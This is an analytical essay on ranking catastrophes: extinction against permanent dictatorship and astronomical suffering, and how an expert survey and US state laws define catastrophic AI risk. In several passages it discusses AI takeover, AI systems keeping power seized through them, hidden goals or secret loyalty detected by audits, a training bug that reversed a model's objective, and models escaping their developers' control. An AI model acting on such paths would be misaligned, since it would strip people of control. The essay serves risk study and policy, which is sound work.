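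Losing the chance to improve makes both oppression and extinction worse. Suppose a free society has a 10% chance of finding a way of life ten times as good as ours and otherwise stays as it is. If a year of life today is worth 1, a year of freedom is worth 1.9 on average. A dictatorship fixed at 0.7 loses 1.2 of that, or 63%, while extinction loses all of it. Extinction is in this case about 1.6 times as bad as the dictatorship, compared with 3.3 times without the chance to improve.

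### Maxipok

Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Scenario O is not an existential catastrophe, so it counts as OK, and someone who followed the rule strictly would see no reason to prevent it.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that Maxipok makes sense only if Dichotomy is true. Dichotomy is the claim that the future is almost certain to be either very good or nearly worthless, whatever we do. If it is true, mild permanent dictatorships are too unlikely to matter. The paper examines three arguments for Dichotomy.

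Bostrom suggested that many civilisations, once good enough, would gradually approach the best possible path, so a society that began with 1% of the value it could have might end up with 90%. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator could learn what was right and not care, or avoid hearing the arguments. Great wealth would not guarantee a good outcome either, because some selfish desires have no limit, such as wanting to collect galaxies like stamps. Even very rich people who ran out of things to buy for themselves and spent the rest on doing good could be wrong about what is good. They might use the galaxies to build endless temples.

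Another argument is that value has a low ceiling. If a hundred billion happy, free people lived on a peaceful, unspoilt Earth, few of us would give that up for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. So perhaps that world already has much of the value that any future could have, and reaching it would not be very hard. But badness seems to have no matching limit, which is also a problem for Parfit's cap on the value of happy people. Futures could then range from good to extremely bad, and there would be no reason to expect them to fall into two groups. Forethought adds that with about 10²² star systems within reach, even a minuscule chance of the worst possible future would make human survival bad on average.

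The best use of resources may also be more than a thousand times as valuable as most others, so that any society that did something else with them would achieve almost nothing by comparison. Some people report enormous differences between experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness seem to grow much more slowly than the physical intensity of light and sound, and pleasure may work similarly. In informal polls, people generally refused a 50% risk of death in exchange for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. Forethought is undecided about this argument.

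Even if the best use of resources is that much better than the rest, different groups may end up with different parts of space. If the groups that use their resources in the best way control 30% of the total, the future will have about 30% of its possible value. Their share could just as easily be 10% or 80%. This seems the most convincing objection to Dichotomy, because it doesn't require us to know which values are right.

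### The world government again

In Forethought's terms, an action's *existential impact* comes from changing the probability of existential catastrophe, and its *trajectory impact* comes from changing how good the future is without one. The strong world government removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes the future 5% less valuable for ever, so its total impact is 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04. It would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5%, or more than 30% if it made the future as bad as scenario O.

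Someone who is unsure about Dichotomy can include that uncertainty in the calculation. If Dichotomy is true, supporting the government gains 0.01 and loses nothing, because every future that avoids catastrophe is about equally good. If it is false, supporting the government loses 0.04. Supporting it therefore makes sense only for someone more than 80% confident in Dichotomy. But if Dichotomy being true would make the future ten times as valuable, 29% confidence would be enough. Forethought argues that we have no reliable way to compare value between moral theories like this, and that some of the methods would make the result depend entirely on the theory with the most extreme claims.

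The best defence of Maxipok is that changes to the future's course usually fade. The 5% loss in the example is so large because it lasts for ever. If the world government became freer after a tenth of the future had passed, the loss would be 0.5%, and preventing extinction would be worth that loss. The loss has to last for more than a fifth of the future to outweigh the gain. Extinction, however, is certain to be permanent for those who die out. People also agree much more about whether survival is good than about which values the future should have, and trying to influence those values may make things worse. Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, which can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer.

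Forethought has two replies to the view that everything except extinction fades. First, that view would support maximising the chance that civilisation survives in some form, which is a different rule from Maxipok. It would give little reason to prevent an AI takeover, since the AI systems would probably carry on a civilisation of their own. Second, Forethought thinks some kind of lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction. That is a judgement about an unprecedented technology, and a reader who thinks lock-in is much less likely can reasonably stay closer to Maxipok.

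The defence works well for a choice between two projects that affect only extinction, where Maxipok gives the right answer. It works less well for a treaty that gives one government control of all advanced AI, because Maxipok ignores how the treaty would affect the quality of the future if we avoid existential catastrophe. Forethought proposes paying attention to any event where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, objects that we don't know how to reduce existential risk, since either slowing AI down or pressing ahead with it might be safer. This is a real difficulty, but it applies at least as much to improving the future in other ways.

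### A human dictator or an AI system

AI could also take power for itself, either suddenly or through the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. People disagree about whether this would be worse than a takeover by a human dictator with obedient AI.

The most obvious reason to prefer the dictator is that an AI system might kill everyone. Most people also have some goodwill towards others, and a ruler with almost unlimited wealth could make everyone comfortable at hardly any cost, whereas an AI system might pursue something that has no value to anyone. On this view, futures under human control are more like one another than like any future under AI control.

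One reason to fear the dictator more is that, according to Forethought, likely dictators tend to be more sadistic, narcissistic, Machiavellian and psychopathic than other people. They might torture their enemies for entertainment, which an AI system with a strange goal would have no reason to do. 80,000 Hours adds that even well-meaning rulers would have little reason to keep serving other people's interests once their power was secure.

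Optimists reply that most historical cruelty served a purpose, such as defeating rivals or extracting wealth, and that a completely secure ruler would have no need for it. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that someone might take power reluctantly, to stop a race to build unsafe AI. It does not find these arguments very convincing, since spite and fanaticism would remain. No ruler has ever been completely secure, so history is weak evidence for either side.

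A small chance of extreme cruelty could outweigh all the good lives under a dictatorship. If the ruler governs as in scenario O, people will have 5,600 trillion good life-years. If the ruler instead creates a trillion digital minds that suffer as in scenario S, but for the whole million years, there will be a million trillion life-years of suffering. On the total view, a chance of about 0.6% that the ruler does this is enough to make the dictatorship worse than extinction on average. The same calculation applies to an AI system that might cause suffering on that scale as a side effect of pursuing its goals.

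An AI takeover might also be better than extinction, or even better than scenario O. If the AI systems built a civilisation worth 80% as much as a free human future, it would be better than the dictatorship on the total view, even if no humans were left. To call an AI takeover worse, we have to judge how good the AI civilisation would be. Forethought points out that people who feel able to make that judgement can't consistently refuse to compare human regimes on the ground that the distant future is unpredictable.

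The two dangers also affect each other. A commenter on Forethought's coup report argues that a human who tried to seize power with AI would make it very easy for the AI systems to keep that power, because the plotter would have to trust them and could not easily use other people to control them. But a developer without competitors would be under less pressure to neglect safety, which could make an AI takeover less likely. 80,000 Hours thinks it is unclear which effect is larger. Some work, such as checking AI systems for hidden goals, helps with both dangers. These checks can reveal a system secretly loyal to its developer or one pursuing its own aims, so a funder can support them without deciding which takeover would be worse.

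## Whether extreme suffering outranks every other harm

A cruel ruler could cause suffering on a vast scale, but AI could also cause it by accident. Some people think enough of this suffering would be worse than extinction. Others go further and think a single tortured life outweighs any number of happy ones.

### How AI could cause an s-risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk sorts s-risks by cause. An *incidental* s-risk is a side effect of pursuing some other goal, an *agential* one is deliberate, and a *natural* one, such as the suffering of animals on other planets, happens without anyone's involvement. AI could cause suffering deliberately or as a side effect in several ways:

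- A civilisation might use huge numbers of digital minds as workers. Slave owners mostly wanted labour, but they tolerated the suffering because they didn't care about their victims.
- An AI system might simulate the evolution of life to predict what other civilisations are like. If the simulation were detailed enough, the simulated animals might really suffer.
- Developers might almost succeed in giving an AI system good values. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, but a small error could turn a system meant to reduce suffering into one that increases it. OpenAI once tried to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, and a bug made the model maximise them instead.
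- AI systems with conflicting goals might create suffering as a tactic against each other, even if none of them wanted it for its own sake.

Alignment work, which tries to make AI do what its developers intend, would prevent some of these outcomes. But it could also give a sadist a more obedient AI and make near misses more likely. The Center therefore doubts that it reliably reduces s-risks.

An s-risk can accompany extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) points out that futures without humans could contain vastly different amounts of suffering. An s-risk can also occur in a future that is good overall, because the definition compares the suffering with past suffering on Earth and ignores happiness. Parfit's enormous civilisation, in which one person in ten billion has a life not worth living, could qualify.

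### When scenario S is worse than extinction

In scenario S, a trillion minds each have a value of −1 a year for a century, a loss equal to 100 trillion good life-years. On the total view, extinction is 80 times as bad because it loses 8,000 trillion. A future that includes scenario S has 98.75% of the value of one without it.

Let k be the number of good years it takes to make up for one year of the minds' suffering. Scenario S is worse than extinction only if

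k × 100 trillion > 8,000 trillion, which means k > 80

The value of k could be that high if the suffering were far more intense than the scenario assumes, or if suffering mattered more than an equal amount of happiness. At −39, the most extreme answer in the British QALY survey, extinction would still outweigh the suffering by about two to one.

The threshold depends on whose lives count. If only people alive today count, extinction eliminates 320 billion good life-years, and scenario S is more than 300 times as bad as extinction even when k is 1.

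The figure of 80 also assumes that ordinary human lives contain no suffering of this kind. Suppose that 1% of future human life-years were as bad as the minds' years, and that the rest were good enough to keep the average at 1. Raising k would then reduce the value of human survival too. Scenario S would be worse than extinction once k passed about 45, and the human future on its own would be worse than nothing once k passed 101.

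Althaus, in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, uses two ratios for this comparison. A person's N-ratio is how much weight they give to bad things relative to good ones, and their E-ratio is how much good they expect in the future relative to bad. In the paper's example, the E-ratio is 101 to 1. The further someone's N-ratio exceeds their E-ratio, the more reason they have to work on s-risks instead of extinction risks.

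### Equal weight for suffering and happiness

On a *symmetric* view, suffering is as bad as an equal amount of happiness is good. If torture is far more intense than any pleasure, this view already gives it a large negative value, and anyone who wants to multiply that value needs a reason other than intensity, which has already been counted.

The symmetric view implies the *Reverse Repugnant Conclusion*, that ten billion long lives of pure agony would be better than some vast number of lives that are not quite worth living. Many philosophers find this very hard to believe, but Mogensen (2022) notes in *The weight of suffering* that the economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson say they cannot see what is repugnant about it. On any view that sums welfare, enough small losses can add up to a great one.

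Surveys suggest that most people give suffering somewhat more weight than happiness. Caviola et al. divided 474 Americans into two groups. One group imagined a world of 1,000 people, some as happy as someone falling in love and the others as unhappy as someone being tortured. The other group imagined a world in which everyone had the same mixture of such happy and unhappy moments. In both groups, participants on average wanted about 75% of the people or moments to be happy before they would call the world better than nothing. That ratio of three to one is far below 80.

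Participants may have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love, so a second experiment used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss. Participants still wanted 72% of people to be happy when both feelings were extreme. But this figure is hard to treat as an exchange rate between happiness and suffering, because participants evidently weren't multiplying intensity by the number of people. When happy people were at +1 and unhappy people at −100, participants asked for only 82% to be happy, while weighing happiness and suffering equally would require more than 99%.

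In an earlier pilot study, the psychologists Rozin and Royzman asked 14 people about a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. Everyone refused to press it, and no one would accept less than 800 minutes of pleasure. This is ten times the threshold of 80, but refusing to hurt someone is different from judging which outcome is worse.

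### Extra weight for suffering

Knutsson and Vinding call a view *suffering-focused* if it gives top priority to reducing suffering. Some of these views allow happiness to make up for suffering, but only if the happiness is much greater than the suffering.

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, supports the special importance of suffering with an example about driving. It seems right to put pedestrians in slightly more danger to rush an injured stranger to hospital and spare them chronic pain, but wrong to create the same danger just to make someone's pleasure more intense. One objection is that people drive to parties all the time, which puts pedestrians at risk for fun. Knutsson answers that entertainment can also relieve boredom and frustration, so it may not be a *pure* benefit, meaning one that reduces nothing bad.

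Knutsson thinks that creating happy people is at best a pure benefit. In his view, a lifeless planet is not a disaster, because nobody is there to miss anything. The people who would suffer in a terrible future are not the people who would have flourished in a good one, so they get nothing in return for the risk. He would treat extinction much like any other event that killed the same number of people. In the comparison with scenario S, this mainly removes future happiness from the harm of extinction, so even a k of 1 is enough to make scenario S worse.

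Lukas Gloor, a researcher on s-risks, has defended another asymmetry, in which each extra happy life adds less value than the last but each extra miserable life is just as bad as the last. As with Parfit's cap on the value of numbers, a large enough population could then be bad overall even if almost everyone in it were happy.

None of these arguments gives a figure for k. Althaus suggests asking people how many humans would have to live in a utopia to make it worth creating if 100 others suffered extremely. An answer of 8,000 would imply a k of 80, if the lives and feelings matched those in the scenarios. But there may be no single rate for all kinds of suffering, since the same person might demand many years of flourishing to make up for a minute of torture and only an hour to make up for a week of depression.

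### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, Vinding starts from the utilitarian aim of maximising happiness minus suffering but questions whether happiness can always outweigh suffering. He thinks we should put people's interest in avoiding extreme suffering above everything else.

Mogensen shows how this conclusion follows from two premises that many people accept:

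1. Some number of tortured lives, such as ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are barely not worth living.
2. Enough lives that are barely not worth living outweigh any group of good lives, however large.

The argument also assumes that the ranking of populations is complete and transitive, and that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to it. Suppose one tortured life were no worse than a million slightly bad ones. Two tortured lives would then be no worse than two million slightly bad ones, and ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion times a million slightly bad ones. That contradicts premise 1. The same reasoning works for any number in place of a million, so a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. By premise 2, some number of slightly bad lives outweighs any group of good lives, so one tortured life does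 too.

Mogensen does not claim that we should accept this conclusion. The next million years will almost certainly include at least one tortured life, so the conclusion seems to make extinction desirable. A defender can reply that the threshold for "tortured" might be so low that perhaps nobody will ever fall below it, but that makes the priority almost irrelevant. A defender can also say that we have reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on which outcome is best, but then extinction is still the better outcome, even if we shouldn't bring it about.

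Giving up completeness doesn't help much, because it still leaves the weaker conclusion that some number of tortured lives outweighs any number of good ones. If that number is ten billion, the trillion minds in scenario S exceed it, provided their suffering is bad enough to count.

Rejecting premise 2 is a more effective reply to the argument. Perhaps the best lives contain things of deep importance, such as autonomy and meaning, which no number of slightly bad lives can outweigh. Torture and a wonderful life would then both matter deeply, and enough wonderful lives could make up for a tortured one. Accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion also blocks the argument, and Mogensen suggests this is a reason to be more sympathetic to the total view.

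People sometimes defend lexical priority with Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. Many readers sympathise with the citizens who leave. Mogensen thinks these readers are reacting to the wrong done to the child. He imagines a case where the child lives in a distant country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on her suffering, although rescuing her would destroy that happiness. In this case, he no longer finds it obvious that the city's happiness matters less than her suffering.

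Lexical priority can also be narrower. Vinding (2022), in *Lexical priority to extreme suffering*, points out that extreme suffering could outrank any amount of mild suffering without outranking premature death or violations of rights. Someone with this view could refuse to accept torture to prevent any number of headaches and still consider extinction worse than scenario S.

### Where the priority begins

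The spectrum argument challenges lexical priority because small steps seem to lead from torture to a stubbed toe. A lexical view apparently has to claim that one pain in the series is worse than any amount of a pain that is almost as bad, or else accept that enough stubbed toes are worse than torture.

Vinding (2020), in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, uses a result by the philosophers Arrhenius and Rabinowicz to show that this doesn't follow. Suppose that enough stubbed toes can be worse than one second of torment, but no number of them can be worse than three seconds. Now consider this series:

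one stubbed toe → one second of torment → two seconds → three seconds

Enough instances of each item are together worse than one instance of the next. For example, two periods of torment lasting two seconds each add up to four seconds, which is worse than three. Yet no number of stubbed toes is as bad as three seconds of torment. The original argument fails because it replaces one bad thing with many milder ones, then relies on the assumption that enough of something even milder can outweigh them all.

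This is a good answer to the claim that lexical views need an abrupt break between single pains, but these views still need a threshold somewhere. In Vinding's example, enough stubbed toes are worse than two seconds of torment, but no number is worse than three seconds. In a series of pains that differ only slightly in intensity, there must be some point where enough of one pain is worse than any amount of the next milder one. Vinding mentions a smoother version in which the total badness of mild pains approaches a limit. Its defenders would still have to say which pains have such a limit, though the boundary could be vague.

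Norcross doubts our intuitions about enormous amounts of mild pain, and his doubts also apply here. In *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, Vinding (2022) answers that people also fail to appreciate how intense the worst suffering is. Both points seem correct, and together they weaken the evidence for a particular exchange rate as much as the evidence for lexical priority. The Center for Reducing Suffering adds that classical utilitarians must accept a century of torture if it prevents enough minor pains, a conclusion many people also find repugnant.

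### A tiny chance of torture

Suppose one project would prevent an otherwise certain, painless extinction, and another would remove a one-in-a-trillion chance that a single digital mind is tortured. Neither project would affect anyone else's chance of being tortured. If any torture is worse than any number of deaths, and we multiply harms by their probabilities, the second project takes priority.

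If we ignore very small probabilities, our choices depend on how we divide up our decisions. As with the headache pill, many separate risks that are each small enough to ignore can together make a terrible result almost certain. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) argues that lexical theories risk becoming irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical.

Vinding replies that lexical priority is less strange in practice than it sounds. Anyone who seems to be in mild pain might be in agony, so helping them reduces the expected amount of extreme suffering. Preventing extreme suffering also requires many kinds of work, from scientific research to better political institutions. Although this explains why a believer in lexical priority would still treat headaches and keep universities open, it doesn't explain why eight billion deaths should count only when two options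 have exactly the same expected amount of extreme suffering.

Vinding also describes a view that avoids this result. On this view, enough mild suffering could in theory be worse than one case of the most extreme suffering, but it would take more than could ever exist in the part of the universe we can reach. The rate is therefore enormous but finite. Preventing a scenario S that has probability p takes priority over preventing certain extinction only if k is greater than 80/p. For a one-in-a-million chance, k would have to exceed 80 million.

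### Time in pain as a separate measure

One way to keep extreme suffering visible without choosing k is to report how long it lasts. Welfare Footprint's *Pain Intensity Categories* sort pain, including fear and other unpleasant feelings, into four levels:

- *Annoying* pain is easy to ignore most of the time.
- *Hurtful* pain makes it hard to concentrate but still allows basic tasks.
- *Disabling* pain takes priority over most activities and prevents most enjoyment.
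- *Excruciating* pain is so severe that people willingly tolerate it for only seconds, and many would choose to die instead.

Researchers estimate the time spent at each level and don't have to convert one into another. Welfare Footprint has used this method to compare ways of stunning chickens with an electrified water bath before slaughter. The estimates for an average bird, in seconds, are:

| Setting | Hurtful | Disabling | Excruciating |
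|---|---|---|---|
| Effective stunning | 62 | 70 | 1 |
| Set to limit damage to the carcass | 68 | 156 | 70 |

The second setting is worse at every level, so effective stunning causes less pain whatever weights we choose. But if another method caused no excruciating pain and ten minutes of disabling pain, we would have to decide how bad a second of excruciating pain is to compare it with effective stunning. The new method would be better on a lexical view, but effective stunning would be better if we gave excruciating pain a low enough weight.

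These figures measure suffering that a DALY cannot register because of its upper limit, but they leave out death. A painless extinction would add no time in pain and would prevent all future human pain. A funder could report lost life-years alongside time in pain, but the two figures would not show whether extinction is worse than scenario S.

Digital minds would also be hard to classify because the method relies on signs such as screaming, shaking, bodily changes and the effect of painkillers. A computer system might have no body, and it could describe agony because its training data included such descriptions.

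### Whether digital minds can suffer at all

If the minds in scenario S can't suffer, nothing bad happens in it. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that digital suffering is philosophically controversial, and large-scale suffering among digital workers is unlikely if minds that barely suffer turn out to be easy to design. The expected loss is proportional to the probability that the minds can suffer, so doubt about this raises the value of k at which scenario S is worse than extinction.

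| Probability that the minds can suffer | Expected loss when k is 1, in good life-years | Scenario S is worse than extinction if k is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 trillion | 80 |
| 50% | 50 trillion | 160 |
| 10% | 10 trillion | 800 |
| 1% | 1 trillion | 8,000 |

A low probability that a being can suffer extremely still matters if there are enough such beings. In Vinding's example, we can help either a billion small beings with a 10% chance of being capable of extreme suffering or a million larger ones with a 51% chance. The small beings take priority because about 100 million of them can be expected to have this capacity, compared with 510,000 of the larger ones. Rounding 10% down to zero would reverse the choice. Vinding adds that such calculations need other checks when the probabilities are unreliable. Estimates of machine consciousness are unreliable in this way.

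Digital minds of the same design would probably all be able to suffer, or none would. A 10% probability that they can suffer therefore means a 10% chance of losing the full 100 trillion and a 90% chance of losing nothing. Under the risk-averse rule that Pettigrew discusses, which squares the probability of the better result, the loss counts as 19 trillion instead of 10 trillion. The threshold for k then falls from 800 to about 420.

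### When preventing s-risks does more good than preventing extinction

*S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures* compares priorities according to the range of futures someone expects. It defines a future's value as the sum of the world's value at each moment until extinction. Work on s-risks looks best if very bad futures have a significant chance of happening. Work on extinction looks best if extinction is likely and any surviving civilisation would probably be moderately good.

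A simple model shows how the ranking can change. Let extinction be worth 0 and a good future worth 1, and suppose a grant could remove a hundredth of either risk. Preventing extinction leaves the ratio of good to terrible futures unchanged, while preventing a terrible future leads to a good one. The last two columns give the gains in ten-thousandths of the value of a good future.

| Chance of extinction | Chance of a terrible future | Value of the terrible future | Gain from extinction work | Gain from s-risk work |
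|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | −1 | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.1% | −100 | 8.9 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 1% | −100 | −1.2 | 101 |

In the first row, work to prevent extinction does 50 times as much good as s-risk work. If the terrible future is a hundred times worse, s-risk work does slightly more good. If that future is also ten times as likely, preventing extinction does harm on average, because survival would too often lead to something worse than extinction.

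A future can have a value of −100 without extra weight on suffering. If a trillion minds suffered as in scenario S for the whole million years, their suffering would outweigh a good human future 125 times over, even on a symmetric view. If the suffering lasted only a century, k would have to be about 8,000 to reach −100. People who disagree about the table may be disagreeing about how long the suffering could last rather than how much it matters.

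They may also disagree about its probability. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that s-risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability. The Center on Long-Term Risk's more recent guide says the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. Both could be right if milder s-risks are much more likely than the worst ones, but the milder ones would then belong nearer the first row. *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures* finds no strong arguments for any particular distribution and suggests people mostly rely on intuition.

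The distribution can also favour a third priority, which is turning a good future into an excellent one. This may be more valuable than preventing extinction if terrible futures are very unlikely and the best futures are far better than merely good ones.

Some people who think survival would increase suffering still don't oppose it. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, expects settling space to increase total suffering but recommends trying to make such a future less bad, because many other people care about humanity's spread. Knutsson similarly looks for ways to prevent extinction without raising the risk of vast suffering, such as preventing wars between great powers. A project that reduced both risks would do good in every row of the model, as long as it reduced the chance of a terrible future enough in the last row.

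## How AI surveys, laws and company policies equate different harms

People who write surveys, laws and safety policies about AI must define "catastrophic" before they can ask about catastrophes or regulate them, so they have less freedom than a philosopher to leave open whether extinction is worse than permanent oppression. A definition that covers both deaths and money, or both deaths and lost freedom, pairs some amount of one harm with some amount of the other. Several such definitions are now in use, and the amount of money they pair with one death varies by a factor of about a thousand.

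### A survey of 272 experts

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare 24 AI risks. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

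The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations carry on as they are, and once assuming that both make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under the first assumption.

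| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between AI developers or countries | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. With cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

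These figures are high, which may be partly because of who answered. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The figures also depend on how "catastrophic" is defined. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for much worse events, such as the deaths of 800 million people. The Delphi study's threshold was a million deaths, and a risk could also reach the top level without killing anyone.

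### What shares the top level

The experts judged severity using a rubric that describes each level in ten areas of harm: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, discrimination, human rights, democratic norms and privacy. The two highest levels include the following:

| Area of harm | Severe (level 4) | Catastrophic (level 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Up to a million deaths | More than a million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |
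| Financial loss | $100 million to $10 billion | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |
| Democratic norms | Democratic institutions break down and an authoritarian government takes over | Democracy collapses worldwide, or "authoritarian lock-in" |
| Discrimination | Conditions like apartheid | Systemic oppression on a global scale |
| Privacy | Breaches that affect more than a million people, up to widespread surveillance | A total surveillance state, or a global loss of privacy |

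The top level therefore contains extinction, permanent dictatorship and a loss of $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage in 2005, so an AI system that did as much damage would count as catastrophic. The level below includes both an authoritarian takeover and a loss of $100 million, which a large company could survive.

Saeri and colleagues doubt that the descriptions within a level are equivalent. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong with more than 100 million deaths instead of one million. Even that could be far too low, because in scenario O the people alive when the dictatorship begins already lose as much as if 2.4 billion of them had died 40 years early.

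Saeri and colleagues adapted the rubric from two existing frameworks and tested it on six experts, who thought aloud as they used it. Disability weights, by comparison, come from surveys of tens of thousands of people. The researchers say that agreeing on better anchors would take a separate Delphi study. They used an imperfect rubric because the alternative was to leave out harms to rights, democracy and privacy.

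MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the study team, describes a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable" under most established frameworks for managing risk. That judgment is easier to accept for a million deaths than for a loss of $100 billion, and the published averages do not separate the two. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify.

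The 18% for centralisation of power is also hard to interpret. The survey's definition of this risk includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so some experts may have been thinking about inequality and others about dictatorship. The five-year limit makes the figure even harder to interpret, since nobody in 2030 could confirm that a new regime was permanent.

### Only the worst harm counts

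Many AI disasters would cause several kinds of harm at once. For these cases, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, told experts to use the highest level that applied. Experts therefore did not have to decide how many deaths are as bad as a rigged election, but other harms at the same or a lower level did not change the rating.

Under the survey's instructions, a banking failure that costs $100 billion and injures nobody is worse than an AI-assisted attack that kills 900,000 people, destroys $9 billion of property and brings an authoritarian government to power. The banking failure counts as catastrophic, while the attack counts only as severe because each of its harms is severe. Most people would surely prefer the banking failure.

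A rule that adds up harms would probably get this case right, but it would need a rate for converting lives and political freedom into money. The highest-level rule has no explicit rates, but someone still had to decide that $100 billion belongs on a higher level than 900,000 deaths.

The rule also makes a catastrophic rating easier to reach, because a risk can qualify in any of ten ways. This may help explain why so many of the 24 risks passed 10%, even though few seem likely to kill a million people by 2030.

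### Turning levels into an average

The survey's ranking by average severity adds another assumption. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the researchers number the levels from 1 to 5 and weight each number by its probability. If experts put 20% on negligible harm, 30% on minor, 30% on substantial, 15% on severe and 5% on catastrophic, the average is

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

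Averaging severity levels treats every step between them as equal, so going from severe to catastrophic counts the same as going from negligible to minor. Substantial physical harm means between 1 and 99 casualties. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm averages 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm, although the second could be expected to kill more than 500,000 people. Risks with the same score can therefore have expected death tolls that differ by a factor of more than 5,000.

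The equal steps affect the published order. Experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophe and gave AI systems pursuing goals in conflict with human ones about a 17% chance, yet only false information is among the top five risks by average severity. It must have scored higher because experts expected it to do more damage at the lower severity levels.

If catastrophic harm scored 50 instead of 5 and the other scores stayed the same, dangerous capabilities would average about 13.2 and false information about 9.2. With equal steps between scores, they almost tie. A score of 50 is no more correct than 5, but someone who thinks a catastrophe is thousands of times as bad as a local disaster should pay more attention to the last column of the table than to the averages.

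### What the experts could not record

The survey included AI welfare as one of its 24 risks, but all ten areas of the rubric describe harm to people, institutions or the natural world, and none covers harm to digital minds. The researchers asked experts to adapt the descriptions of human rights violations to AI systems. Experts found this difficult, and some instead rated the danger that people will make bad decisions because they wrongly believe AI systems are conscious. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and warn against reading its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant.

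One expert commented that AI welfare is almost certainly not a problem, but that there is perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of suffering "many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming". If that outcome is rated 5, the top of the scale, and the other 999,999 chances are rated 1, for negligible, the average severity is 1.000004. Even greater suffering would not raise the average, because the scale stops at 5. Someone who multiplies probability by badness might consider the same risk one of the most important on the list.

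*Diffuse harm* is also hard to fit into the rubric. None of the ten areas covers lost skills or friendships, so experts who worried about these had nowhere obvious to record them. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence, loss of autonomy and weaker social ties, ranked only 20th by average severity, but it came eighth when a separate question let all the experts choose the three risks that concerned them most.

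Another possible explanation is that the difference comes from people outside the field, since everyone could name overreliance as a concern but only experts who said they knew about it rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues mention both explanations, but their data can't separate them.

Scenario D would be similarly awkward to rate. Its losses add up to the equivalent of 80 million early deaths, 80 times the threshold for catastrophic physical harm, but nobody in it dies or is injured. Experts could call it catastrophic only if they thought the confusion amounted to a global breakdown of truth and trust, which seems too strong a description of a 1% loss.

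### Thresholds in California and New York

State laws in the US use narrower definitions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most computationally intensive AI models. Under the text as enacted, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" has to meet three conditions:

1. A model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.
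2. All this harm would come from a single incident.
3. In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and managing such risks. They must also report certain incidents to the state, including some with far fewer victims. For example, a developer must report losing control of a model if even one person is injured as a result.

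New York's RAISE Act originally defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In March 2026 the governor signed amendments that brought the law closer to California's. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* finds that the two states now define catastrophic risk identically. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

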